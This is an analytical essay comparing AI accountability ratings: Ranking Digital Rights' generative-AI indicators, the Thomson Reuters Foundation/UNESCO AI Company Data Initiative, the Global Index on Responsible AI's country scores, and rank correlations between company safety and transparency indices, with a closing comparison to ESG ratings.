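Ranking Digital Rights' *Call for Feedback* (2023) set out draft indicators for consumer services that generate text or images, such as ChatGPT. The project left the underlying foundation models to others, but expected companies to check any model they used from another developer. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on such a model would have to explain how it made sure the developer had done enough about bias. This follows the UN Principles, under which a company's responsibility extends to harms linked to its suppliers.

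The draft also covered remedies, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves out. To earn full credit, a company would need a complaints process for people who believe the service has violated their rights. It would also have to publish its deadlines, the number of complaints it receives and evidence that it provides remedies.

The rule on consent was harder to adapt. Under the existing index, companies should get people's explicit consent before using their personal information to train algorithms. The draft kept this rule for data that a company uses to adapt a model to its own service. But for the original training of a foundation model, the company could earn full credit if the model's developer clearly explained why it had not been able to ask for consent.

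The project lowered the standard because it wants its standards to be attainable, and developers who train on billions of web pages can't ask everyone who wrote them. This reasoning has some merit, because an indicator on which every company scored zero couldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones or give anyone a reason to improve. But an explanation gives people no control over their data, and the change bases the standard for protecting a right on what the industry already does. Giving partial credit for an explanation would have kept the original standard as the goal and still rewarded developers for being open.

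In July 2023, Ranking Digital Rights promised in *Provide Feedback on RDR's Draft Generative AI Accountability Indicators* that it would "soon" publish a scorecard based on the draft. In the October version of the draft, it still planned to do so that autumn, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The project moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024 and produced the 2025 index there.

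The move also affected which companies the ranking covered. The 2025 edition dropped Yahoo, which had scored relatively well in earlier years, because its private-equity ownership didn't fit the Alliance's selection criteria, a reason unrelated to its treatment of users.

In April 2026 the project left the Alliance and became independent again. The nonprofit Superbloom Design is now its fiscal sponsor, and experts from the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable help lead its main research, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (2026). The project promises a new programme on the transparency, power and partnerships of companies that sell generative AI. It also plans quick investigations of companies outside the current index, including surveillance and gaming firms, and of subjects beyond privacy and freedom of expression. By November 2026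 the project's news page listed work on virtual private networks and a report on surveillance at the football World Cup, but no ratings of generative AI.

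## The AI Company Data Initiative: one questionnaire for many industries

The AI Company Data Initiative covers banks, mining companies and retailers as well as technology firms, and focuses more on how they use AI than on how they develop it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the corporate foundation of the information company Thomson Reuters, runs it with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Their 2026 report covers 2,972 companies but gives none of them a public score, so the initiative is not a rating in the same sense as the others. Its percentages show the share of companies that publicly describe a practice, such as assessing the effects of their AI, but journalists, and sometimes the Foundation itself, have treated them as the share that carry out the practice.

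### Fourteen participants

The initiative centres on a free, voluntary questionnaire, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the IR Society magazine. Few companies answered it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO thank 14 companies, including SAP, Vodafone and the chemicals company BASF, for sharing their practices in the first year. That is fewer than one in 200 of the companies covered, so almost all the data comes from public documents, although the report sometimes refers to "respondents".

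One investor's experience suggests why so few companies took part. The Swiss asset manager ESG-AM asked four companies to complete the questionnaire. A telecommunications company completed it after a call with the initiative's staff. A semiconductor company said it lacked the resources, a large technology company said it already published plenty, and a consumer electronics company never replied. Not completing the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a company manages AI badly.

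To choose the sample, the team estimated how much risk AI poses to workers and human rights in each sector and gave riskier sectors more places. It ranked the companies in each sector by market value and number of employees and took the largest. It then adjusted the list so that about 60% of companies came from developed markets, and replaced some lower-ranked companies with ones that investors had nominated. The results describe large listed companies, and typical businesses probably publish less.

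The team aimed for 3,000 companies but left out 28 because it found too little information about them. Leaving out the most secretive companies makes the results look slightly better. Counting all 28 as having no AI strategy would lower the share of companies with one from 43.7% to 43.3%.

A large language model then read each company's annual reports, privacy policies, web pages on AI and similar documents, and filled in the questionnaire. It could answer a question only if a document stated the answer explicitly. It put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field and marked the answer "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, but the report doesn't give an error rate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by comparison, publishes how often its two scorers agreed.

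The strict rule prevents the model from giving credit for vague hints, but it also excludes practices that companies describe indirectly. The method chapter does not explain how the team handled documents in languages other than English, which matters because 43% of the companies are in Asia.

Outsiders can't check how a particular company was coded. Participants receive a scorecard that compares them with their peers, and investors who support the project get access to the data. Everyone else sees only totals and a few case studies, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe as neither endorsements nor ratings.

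### From UNESCO's principles to company questions

The questions come from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a legally non-binding text that the agency's member states adopted in November 2021. Some of the questionnaire's wording follows it closely. One question is how a company ensures the "auditability and traceability of (the working of) AI systems", a phrase that also appears in the Recommendation, brackets included.

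Other questions turn advice for governments into questions for companies:

| Subject of the question | What the Recommendation asks for | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Study effects on human rights, workers, privacy and the environment | Mainly governments, which should also get companies to do this |
| Environment | Assess and reduce energy use and carbon emissions | Governments and companies |
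| Staff responsible for AI ethics | Consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer | Companies, with government encouragement |
| Retraining | Help employees whose jobs are at risk | Governments, working with companies and unions |
| Training data | Keep checking its quality | Governments, through national data strategies |
| Personal data | Let people see and erase their data in AI systems | Governments, through law |
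| Complaints | Investigate and put right the harm AI causes | Governments, with companies providing some of the remedies |

This is a reasonable way to make the Recommendation useful to businesses. Parts of the Recommendation address them directly, such as its call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence, much as the UN Guiding Principles do. But it provides little basis for some of the questions. The initiative's best-known finding is about company AI strategies, while the Recommendation encourages governments to write national and regional ones.

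The Recommendation also calls for effort in proportion to the risk. UNESCO wants risk assessments where AI could cause harm, and broad testing before release for systems that could threaten human rights. A company that uses AI only to filter spam would hardly need a human rights study. But without one, it counts the same in the initiative's results as a company that screens job applicants with AI and hasn't assessed the effects.

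### What companies publish

| Practice | Share that disclose it | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | All 2,972 companies |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% | All companies |
| AI training or reskilling for employees | 31% | All companies |
| At least one kind of impact assessment | 28% | All companies |
| Policies to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% | All companies |
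| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% | All companies |
| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | All companies |
| Environmental impact assessment | 11% | All companies |
| Human rights impact assessment | 7% | All companies |
| Ethical impact assessment | 5% | All companies |
| Process for employees' complaints about AI | 2.3% | All companies |
| Policy on the quality of training data | 24% | Companies with an AI strategy |
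| Consulting diversity staff on AI projects | 7.4% | The 447 companies that disclose using AI in human resources |

Companies are much more likely to announce a strategy or name a committee than to describe how they control particular systems. Only 2.7% disclose a model registry, a central list of the AI models they use and their versions. The 31% figure for training also includes more limited efforts, since only 12% of all companies describe structured, organisation-wide programmes.

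Published figures differ on how many companies have publicly committed to a governance framework. When the report came out, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO announced that one in ten had, and Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* repeated the 10%. The report's summary gives 13%, and one page of the report gives 28.7%, which must be a mistake. The report puts the share at 34% in communication services, 27% in information technology, 24% in finance, 10% in industrials and 3% in energy. Even if the other six sectors averaged 15%, about the most the report allows for, the total would be only 17%.

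Even 13% probably overstates voluntary commitment. The question is about voluntary codes and standards, but 53% of the companies counted as following a framework cite the EU AI Act, which is a law. Only 23.6% of them cite more than one framework, so at least 29% cite only the Act. Excluding that 29% lowers the share to about 9% of all companies. Some of the excluded companies are outside the EU and may have chosen to follow the Act, but it also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe.

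The impact assessment figures have also caused confusion. Katie Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 18% "of those companies that conduct some form of impact assessment" carry out a data protection assessment. That would be about 150 companies, but the report's main text makes clear that the figure is 18% of all companies, or 535. Fewer than one in ten companies disclose a human rights assessment, and fewer than one in ten disclose an ethical one. If no company discloses both, up to 12% could disclose at least one of the two.

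An earlier release, from November 2025, covered about 1,000 companies in 13 sectors and also used public data, according to Context's *In Data*. Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* reports that 48% of these companies had an AI strategy or guidelines, and that 97% did not consider the environmental impact of AI when deciding whether to deploy it. The lower figure of 43.7% in the 2026 report doesn't show that companies dropped their strategies, because that report's sample was about three times larger and had a different mix of sectors. Nor does the 11% that now report an environmental assessment show that environmental practice improved, because the two environmental figures measure different things.

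### Sector, region and size

Results differ widely by sector. In communication services, which includes telecoms and media, 65% of companies disclose an AI strategy, compared with 25% in energy. About 30% of IT and financial companies let users ask for their data to be deleted and no longer processed by AI, compared with 16% of all companies.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute this mainly to how much each sector uses AI. Communications and finance involve a lot of data and office work that AI can partly automate, so companies there adopt it sooner and come under pressure to control it. PwC's figures on job advertisements support this, as demand for specialist AI skills is about five times higher in information and communication than in other sectors. IT companies also face questions from business customers, and many already check suppliers' security using procedures that they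 can extend to AI.

The report attributes regional differences to regulation. It finds that 19% to 23% of companies in the UK and the rest of Europe disclose policies to protect workers from AI, compared with 7% in Asia and under 9% in Latin America and Africa. But together with the global average of 14%, these figures imply a rate of about a fifth for North America and Australasia combined. The United States has no general federal AI law, so strict European regulation can't fully explain the differences.

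Company size probably accounts for some of the gap. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% disclose an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Half of the smaller group is in Asia, while 45% of the larger group is in North America. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* mentions size as a factor. But the published figures don't compare companies of similar size across regions, so readers can't tell how much of Asia's low rate comes from size rather than law, language or actual neglect of workers.

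### What a missing statement means

The report warns that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", but writers can easily overlook this warning. Fowler writes that 72% of companies "do not conduct any impact assessment", but the finding is that they do not report one. Eco-Business says that only 7% of the Asian companies use AI with adequate safeguards for workers, but 7% is the share that disclose any safeguards. Those safeguards may not be adequate, and other companies may have safeguards they don't disclose.

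If companies' statements are true, the share that disclose a practice is a minimum. The actual share depends on how many of the companies that follow the practice also publish it:

share that do it = share that disclose it / share of those doing it that disclose it

The data show that 28% of companies disclose an assessment of their AI's impact, but not how many carry one out. The true figure is 28% if every company that does an assessment discloses it, and 56% if only half do.

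The report's finding on deleting personal data shows how large the gap can be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and the UK has a similar law, so most large companies in both places must have a way to handle such requests. Yet only about 25% of the European and British companies publicly describe one that covers AI. Some of the rest may be breaking the law, and others may not use personal data in AI, but many probably have an ordinary privacy procedure that would cover an AI system without mentioning it.

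The figure for complaints has a similar weakness. Of the 2.3% of companies with a process for complaints about AI, 26% rely on a general whistleblowing channel. Many other large companies have such a channel, and an employee could presumably use it to report a biased hiring tool, but these companies get no credit unless they connect the channel to AI in writing. The 2.3% figure therefore doesn't support Fowler's conclusion that harmed workers have "almost nowhere" to turn. A dedicated process may still work better, because staff who handle general complaints may not recognise a problem with an algorithm.

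Missing disclosure is also stronger evidence of weak AI safeguards in some industries than in others. A software company that sells AI has good reason to publish its safeguards, because customers ask about them before they buy. If it publishes nothing about its training data or testing, it may well have few safeguards to report. A mining company might buy AI that predicts when its trucks will need repairs. It trains no models of its own, its copper buyers have little reason to ask about AI, and its safety report may cover the trucks without using the word "AI".

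Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 100 software companies and half of 100 mining companies assess the impact of their AI. Of the 50 software companies that do, 40 disclose it, compared with only 5 of the 50 mining companies. Of the 60 software companies that disclose nothing, 10 (17%) carry out assessments. Of the 95 such mining companies, 45 (47%) do. A blank answer is therefore much stronger evidence of a missing assessment for a software company than for a mining company.

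A company may have considered a topic even if its entry is blank, as two participants from heavy industry illustrate. The cement producer Cementos Argos told the initiative that its general human rights policy is the foundation for all its other policies, including those on AI. A language model used to find explicit statements about AI might not count such a policy. BASF tracks the energy use and emissions of its internal AI and finds them negligible next to those of its chemical plants. Another chemicals company could reasonably reach the same conclusion and leave the subject out of its annual report.

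A mining company should still disclose some information. If it replaces drivers with autonomous trucks, it needs a plan for those workers as much as a bank that automates its call centre does. Some of its AI may also be easy to miss, because UNESCO's definition includes robots and systems that plan or control physical work, which the company may call automation.

A very low figure can still be informative, particularly when companies have a reason to publicise the practice. Only 7% of companies disclose a human rights impact assessment. If half of all companies carried them out, 86% of those companies would have to be leaving them undisclosed. That seems unlikely, because investors and campaigners ask for these assessments and companies can gain credit by mentioning them. A model registry is an internal tool with little publicity value, so the 2.7% figure is much weaker evidence of how many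 companies have one.

The initiative could make its results clearer by separating companies that say they lack a practice from those that don't mention it. It often combines them, as in the figure of 87.6% of companies without a disclosed policy on human oversight. It should also report companies that don't use AI separately. In a McKinsey survey that Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite, 88% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, so there is little or nothing to assess at the other 12%.

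The 14 participants offer a more direct test of how often companies have practices they don't disclose. The initiative invited companies to review and add to what the language model had found in their public documents, so it should be able to compare the answers before and after. If many blanks became "yes", that would show how many practices the public data misses. The comparison would give readers only a first estimate, because 14 volunteers can't represent almost 3,000 companies and their own answers may be too generous.

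## The Global Index on Responsible AI: scoring countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores countries, not companies. Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 for its laws, policies and institutions on AI, and for what people there do to put responsible AI into practice. In the July 2026 edition, France came fourth of 135 countries. That same month, Mistral, the best-known French developer, got an F and came last in the AI Safety Index. The two results don't conflict, because the AI Safety Index rates companies.

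### Who runs it

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank with a team of 13, produces the index. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), it began there because Europeans and North Americans dominated the debate about what governments should do, and few comparable data existed on most other places. Rachel Adams, the Center's founder, writes in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) that the future of AI shouldn't be left to those with the most technological power.

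This aim affects what the index covers. Of the 138 countries in the first edition, 41 were African, and one topic is whether countries protect local languages and cultures in AI. To avoid a standard that came only from rich countries, the Center built the index partly on UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states had adopted.

Much of the money comes from rich countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre has funded both editions, with help from the American aid agency USAID for the first and the British Foreign Office for the second, so these governments are paying for an index that ranks them. The index shows no obvious favouritism, and Canada's score of 55 in 2026 is well below the leaders' scores. The Center that produces the index also works with Google and Meta on other projects, which would be a more serious problem if it rated companies.

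### How the 2024 edition scored countries

The first edition covered 19 topics in three domains, which the index calls dimensions:

- Human rights (7 topics) includes children's rights, gender equality, discrimination, data protection and the protection of workers.
- Governance (9 topics) includes national AI policy, impact assessments, transparency, safety and access to a remedy for harm.
- Capacities (3 topics) is about competition authorities, skills in the public sector and international cooperation.

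For every topic, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | National laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines | 40% |
| Government actions | Steps to develop or carry out a framework, and other government initiatives | 40% |
| Non-state actors | Relevant work by universities, civil society groups and companies | 20% |

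*Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025) describes how one researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, or 98 per topic. The researcher chose from set answers and had to support each choice with evidence. Regional team leaders, outside reviewers and the core team then checked the work. Local researchers know which ministry might have published something and can usually read it in the original language. But a strict researcher in one country and a generous one in another could score similar laws differently, and the reviewers have to catch this.

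The index team converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, averaged the 19 topics for each kind of evidence, and multiplied the result by a country coefficient:

score for one kind of evidence = coefficient × average of the 19 topics

The coefficient, which can't fall below 0.25, comes from World Bank and Freedom House data on issues such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. If two countries have identical AI laws that average 60 points, a country with a coefficient of 1 keeps all 60, while one with the minimum keeps 15.

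The adjustment has a sensible purpose, because a right to challenge an algorithm is of little use where the courts don't work. But up to three quarters of a country's points can then depend on data that have nothing to do with AI. The adjustment also tends to widen the gap in scores between rich and poor countries, since rich ones generally do better on the World Bank's measures.

### Where companies enter

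Companies can earn points for their country only as non-state actors. The researchers found more than 350 private firms working on the index's topics, along with over 500 universities and over 400 civil society groups. All non-state actors share the 20% weight, so their combined work on any one topic can add at most 20/19 points, or about one point, to a country's total.

A firm's programme against biased algorithms could therefore raise its country's score slightly, but the score would not directly fall if a firm's own algorithm discriminated against job applicants. Adams and colleagues list "the actions or impacts of big tech and AI companies" among the things the index does not measure.

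### How Georgia got 17.83

Georgia ranked 60th in 2024. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024) gives the evidence behind the country's score. IDFI, a Georgian research institute, helped produce the index by coordinating data collection for Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

Georgia had no national AI policy. Its central bank had issued an order on managing the risks of statistical and AI models, which touched on five of the nine governance topics but applied only to the financial sector. A data protection law let people contest automated decisions about them. With these and a few other documents, Georgia scored 28.30 for frameworks. The government had done little beyond writing rules, so it scored only 7.93 for actions. Universities and civil society groups were more active, and non-state actors scored 16.69. The total is:

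0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

If the government's actions had scored as high as its frameworks, Georgia would have had about 26 points.

Georgia did relatively well on capacities partly because it had adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, which counted as international cooperation. Most other countries cited the Recommendation too, and international cooperation was the highest-scoring topic worldwide, so credit for it does little to distinguish countries.

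The 2024 edition also didn't assess how good a law or programme was. It used government actions, together with the coefficient, as a rough guide to whether frameworks worked. Countries can therefore reach similar totals with different combinations of scores. Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did the reverse. Kumar and colleagues add that relying on public evidence may reward governments for being open rather than effective, much as company ratings can. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the 2024 data, warns that a low score may only mean a country is at an early stage of using AI or lacks the institutions to write AI-specific rules.

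### The 2026 edition

The Center released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It uses evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, gathered by 135 local experts. Older laws evidently still count, since the new report credits Nigeria with its June 2023 Data Protection Act, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*.

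There are now five domains. The Center's press release, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, includes findings that bear on each:

| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| AI use in public services | 18% of countries require disclosure of the government's own AI systems |
| Ethics and sustainability | 27% have a framework on AI's environmental effects, and most of these are not binding |
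| Inclusion and diversity | 35% have a framework on cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Labour and skills | 53% have a framework on retraining, but only 29% have one on protecting workers |
| Trust and safety | 36% have a framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier |

The kinds of evidence also changed. They are now AI policy (both the rules and their implementation), civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. The press release doesn't give their weights or mention any credit for companies' own initiatives, so companies may have an even smaller part in the score than before.

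European countries took the top ten places. The scores below come from the press release, except Thailand's, which comes from a July 2026 article by the Thai news site PostToday.

| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Norway (1st) | 74.66 |
| Italy (2nd) | 72.71 |
| Ireland (3rd) | 71.39 |
| France (4th) | 70.32 |
| Netherlands (5th) | 69.58 |
| Brazil (11th) | 63.30 |
| Japan | 55.66 |
| Canada | 55.17 |
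| United States | 53.34 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 51.64 |
| South Korea | 47.69 |
| Nigeria (38th) | 45.93 |
| China | 43.58 |
| Thailand (60th) | 36.99 |
| World average | about 35 |

The average score was 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Nigeria led Africa, where the average was 22. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, cautions that a high ranking isn't the same as deploying AI.

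Many of the rules behind these scores are weak. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 are not binding. Where a framework was active, the Center found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Some of the African frameworks it counts are still drafts. Governments also do worse at controlling their own AI than at writing rules on AI in general. The researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

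### Why the two editions can't be compared

In November 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025), an invitation to web developers, promised that the next edition would include comparisons over time. The total scores don't support such comparisons:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 86.16 (Netherlands) | 74.66 (Norway) |
| 60th place | 17.83 (Georgia) | 36.99 (Thailand) |
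| Netherlands | 86.16 | 69.58 |
| United States | 72.80 | 53.34 |
| African average | 5.83 | 22 |

Scores fell at the top and rose sharply lower down. The rise may be partly real, because governments in the Global South now address many more of the index's topics. The fall at the top probably comes from a change in the method. Countries in the Global North also have more rules than before, and it would be strange if the Netherlands had lost 17 points while most of its neighbours were adding to theirs.

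The country coefficient may explain part of it. In 2024 a weak legal system could remove most of a country's points. If the Center now scores such conditions separately and adds them in, poorer countries would lose much less. The Center hasn't confirmed this, and the new topics would also have changed the scores.

The United States lost over 19 points. Policy may account for some of that decline, since the president revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in early 2025. But it probably doesn't account for most of it, because the Netherlands lost nearly as many points and Germany lost at least 13.

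Counts of countries with a given kind of rule are safer to compare, provided that the definitions stayed similar. The number of countries with a framework on gender and AI rose from 24 in 2024 to 55 in 2026, while the number with one on protecting workers rose only from 33 to 39. The Global Center on AI Governance also reports that the average number of topics covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. These figures don't depend on the index's weighting, and they show that governments are writing more rules.

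### Reading a country's score as a company's

A high country score doesn't mean that a developer based there is safer. Assuming so is an example of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about one member of a group from a figure for the whole group. The mistake is worse than usual here because a country's score on this index isn't an average of anything its companies do, whereas its average income is at least an average of what its people earn.

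The clearest example is France, which scored 27 points more than China even though all three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index finished above Mistral, a French company. France's score reflects public rules and institutions, which Mistral can't take credit for. Mistral's F doesn't show that French law is weak, because a company can obey the law and still publish very little about safety.

Companies from the same country also differ too much for a single national score to describe them all. IBM and xAI are both American, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM 95 and xAI 14.

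Much of a country's score also depends on things no company controls. One of the five domains covers the government's use of AI in its own services. In 2024 a country could gain points for training civil servants and lose them for corruption. Even the rules aimed at companies may have little effect if they are voluntary or unenforced.

A large developer has to follow the rules of the countries where it sells as well as those where it is based. The Kyrgyz Republic scored almost as high as the United States, but its people can use the same foreign chatbots as everyone else, so readers can learn very little about those chatbots from the country's score.

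Good rules might still raise the average standard of a country's companies, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the AI Company Data Initiative, European companies were more likely than Asian ones to disclose protections for workers, though differences in company size may explain some of that. But a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey rated how fully companies had put responsible AI practices in place, on a scale from 1 to 4, and in 2025 companies in Asia and the Pacific averaged 2.5 and those in Europe 2.3, although European countries dominate the index. The survey left out China and relied on what business leaders said about their own organisations, so it is weak evidence that Asian companies are ahead. It does suggest that, even averaged across a region, companies can differ from what their governments' scores would lead one to expect.

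### What the index adds to a company rating

The index is more useful for understanding the conditions in which a company operates. Laws are among those conditions. In the same survey, 60% of organisations said that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the EU AI Act.

The meaning of a disclosure depends on whether the law requires it. Suppose two companies each publish an assessment of how their hiring software affects applicants, but only the first is legally required to. Its report is mainly evidence of compliance, so an investor can learn more about a company's priorities from the second report, which was voluntary. If neither had published, the first company might be breaking the law, while the second would only be less open than it could be.

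The index also helps show whether people can hold a company to account. In 2024, only 35 of the 138 countries had a framework on remedies for harm from AI, and only 43 had one on impact assessments. A company's promise to handle complaints fairly matters more where people harmed by AI have no other way to seek a remedy. The promise is also harder to enforce there, so a rater should check more closely whether the company keeps it.

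For this purpose, the evidence on a single topic is much more useful than a country's overall score, and the relevant country is often the one where the affected people live. An analyst studying a chatbot popular with Nigerian teenagers could start with the rules that the 2026 report credits to Nigeria, rather than with the country's overall score of 45.93. Media Rights Agenda lists a requirement for parental consent before anyone processes children's data, and a ban on decisions about people based solely on automated processing. The analyst could then check whether the company asks for parental consent.

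The details also show which companies a rule covers, which a country's overall score does not. In Georgia, which scored 17.83, the central bank's order applied to a bank that used AI to approve loans, but not to a shop that used it to set prices. Customers of either business could contest an automated decision under the data protection law, although IDFI points out that the law didn't provide for repairing damage caused by an AI system.

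## How the same companies fare under different ratings

The four company rankings cover 29 companies between them, counting X separately from xAI. Only ten appear in more than one ranking, and only Google and Meta appear in all four. Anthropic does well and xAI does badly in every ranking that includes them, but other companies' positions vary a good deal.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Ranking Digital Rights |
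|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence from* | *About December 2025* | *Up to 3 June 2026* | *Models current in May 2025* | *Up to August 2024* |
| *Companies ranked* | *12* | *9* | *13* | *14* |
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 46 (4th) | not rated |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 35 (7th) | not rated |
| Google | 20% (5th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 41 (5th) | 49% (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (4th) | 1.32 (4th) | 31 (9th) | 47% (3rd) |
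| Amazon | 18% (joint 6th) | not rated | 39 (6th) | 27% (joint 13th) |
| Microsoft | 18% (joint 6th) | not rated | not rated | 50% (1st) |
| xAI | 16% (joint 8th) | 0.65 (7th) | 14 (joint 12th) | not rated |
| Alibaba | not rated | 0.87 (6th) | 26 (10th) | 33% (joint 9th) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0.47 (8th) | 32 (8th) | not rated |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 (9th) | 18 (11th) | not rated |

The scores in the SaferAI column come from Stelling and colleagues' paper, not the July 2026 update. The table also treats related organisations as one company. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, while Ranking Digital Rights rates Alphabet itself on services such as YouTube. The oldest and newest evidence dates are nearly two years apart, so some differences between columns may be changes over time.

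### Why ranks are easier to compare than scores

The raw scores are on different scales. Anthropic's 34% is the highest score SaferAI gave, while its 46 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks fourth. Google got 20% from SaferAI and 49% from Ranking Digital Rights, but its human rights policies are not necessarily more than twice as good as its safety framework, because SaferAI's standard is harder to meet. Google's 20% is above the median SaferAI score.

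Ranks remove the difference in scale, but they depend on which other companies are in the list. OpenAI ranks second in SaferAI's ratings and seventh for transparency, partly because SaferAI doesn't rate IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, which are all ahead of OpenAI on transparency. Among the six companies that both projects rate, OpenAI is second in SaferAI's ratings and fourth for transparency. A fair comparison therefore requires ranking only the companies that both projects rate.

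Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between companies. Wan and colleagues point out that the five companies in their index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are all in the middle of the results. Only 15 points separate the highest from the lowest of the five, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a small difference in disclosure can move a company several places. DeepSeek ranks fourth for transparency among the eight companies that the index shares with the AI Safety Index, but it scored only 32, and Stanford University (2025) described both DeepSeek and Meta as "quite opaque".

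### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula, Spearman's, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum(d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index share five companies. The calculation for the two latest editions of the index is:

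| Company | SaferAI rank | Winter 2025 rank | d² | Summer 2026 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

Winter 2025: 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

Summer 2026: 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

With only five companies, even correlations this high are weak evidence that the rankings agree. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. If one of the rankings were random, 14 of those orders (12%) would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, and 5 (4%) would give 0.9 or more. The winter result could therefore plausibly be due to chance, and the summer result only just passes the 5% test that researchers commonly use.

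The correlations also depend on small gaps between scores. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 points and Meta 1.10. SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind are one percentage point apart. If both gaps had been reversed, the winter correlation would have been 1. SaferAI's evidence is also closer in date to the winter edition, yet its scores agree better with the summer one, so the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 may well be luck.

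The same formula gives these results for every pair of rankings, using the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index:

| Rankings compared | Shared companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index | 5 | 0.9 |
| AI Safety Index and Foundation Model Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and Foundation Model Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index and Ranking Digital Rights | 4 | 0.4 |
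| SaferAI and Ranking Digital Rights | 4 | about −0.1 |
| AI Safety Index and Ranking Digital Rights | 3 | 1 |

The perfect score in the last row is the least informative figure in the table, because two random orderings of three companies match one time in six. The 0.79 for eight companies is the best supported, because fewer than one in 40 random orderings would match that well. This agreement probably reflects the credit both projects give for publishing information.

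Comparing two companies at a time can be more useful. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in all three rankings that include them. In SaferAI's ranking, the lead is one point and depends on how the four domains are weighted, because OpenAI scores higher on two of them. The transparency result depends less on the weights. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, for its scheme to reward people who find flaws in its AI and for its policy on keeping and deleting data. By their totals, Anthropic earned 13 that OpenAI didn't, so OpenAI could lead only if its two points counted for more than those 13 combined.

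### Lessons from ESG ratings

Investors have had a similar problem for longer with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' scores for the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. These are correlations between scores, not ranks, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures above. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99. A company in one ESG agency's top tenth could be below average with another.

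The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope divergence** arises when agencies cover different matters. One may score lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement divergence** arises when they score the same matter differently. To judge how a company treats its workers, one agency may look at how many leave and another at how many go to court.
- **Weight divergence** arises when they disagree on how much each matter should count.

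To separate the three, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced the agency's totals from those averages. These estimates accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in the totals.

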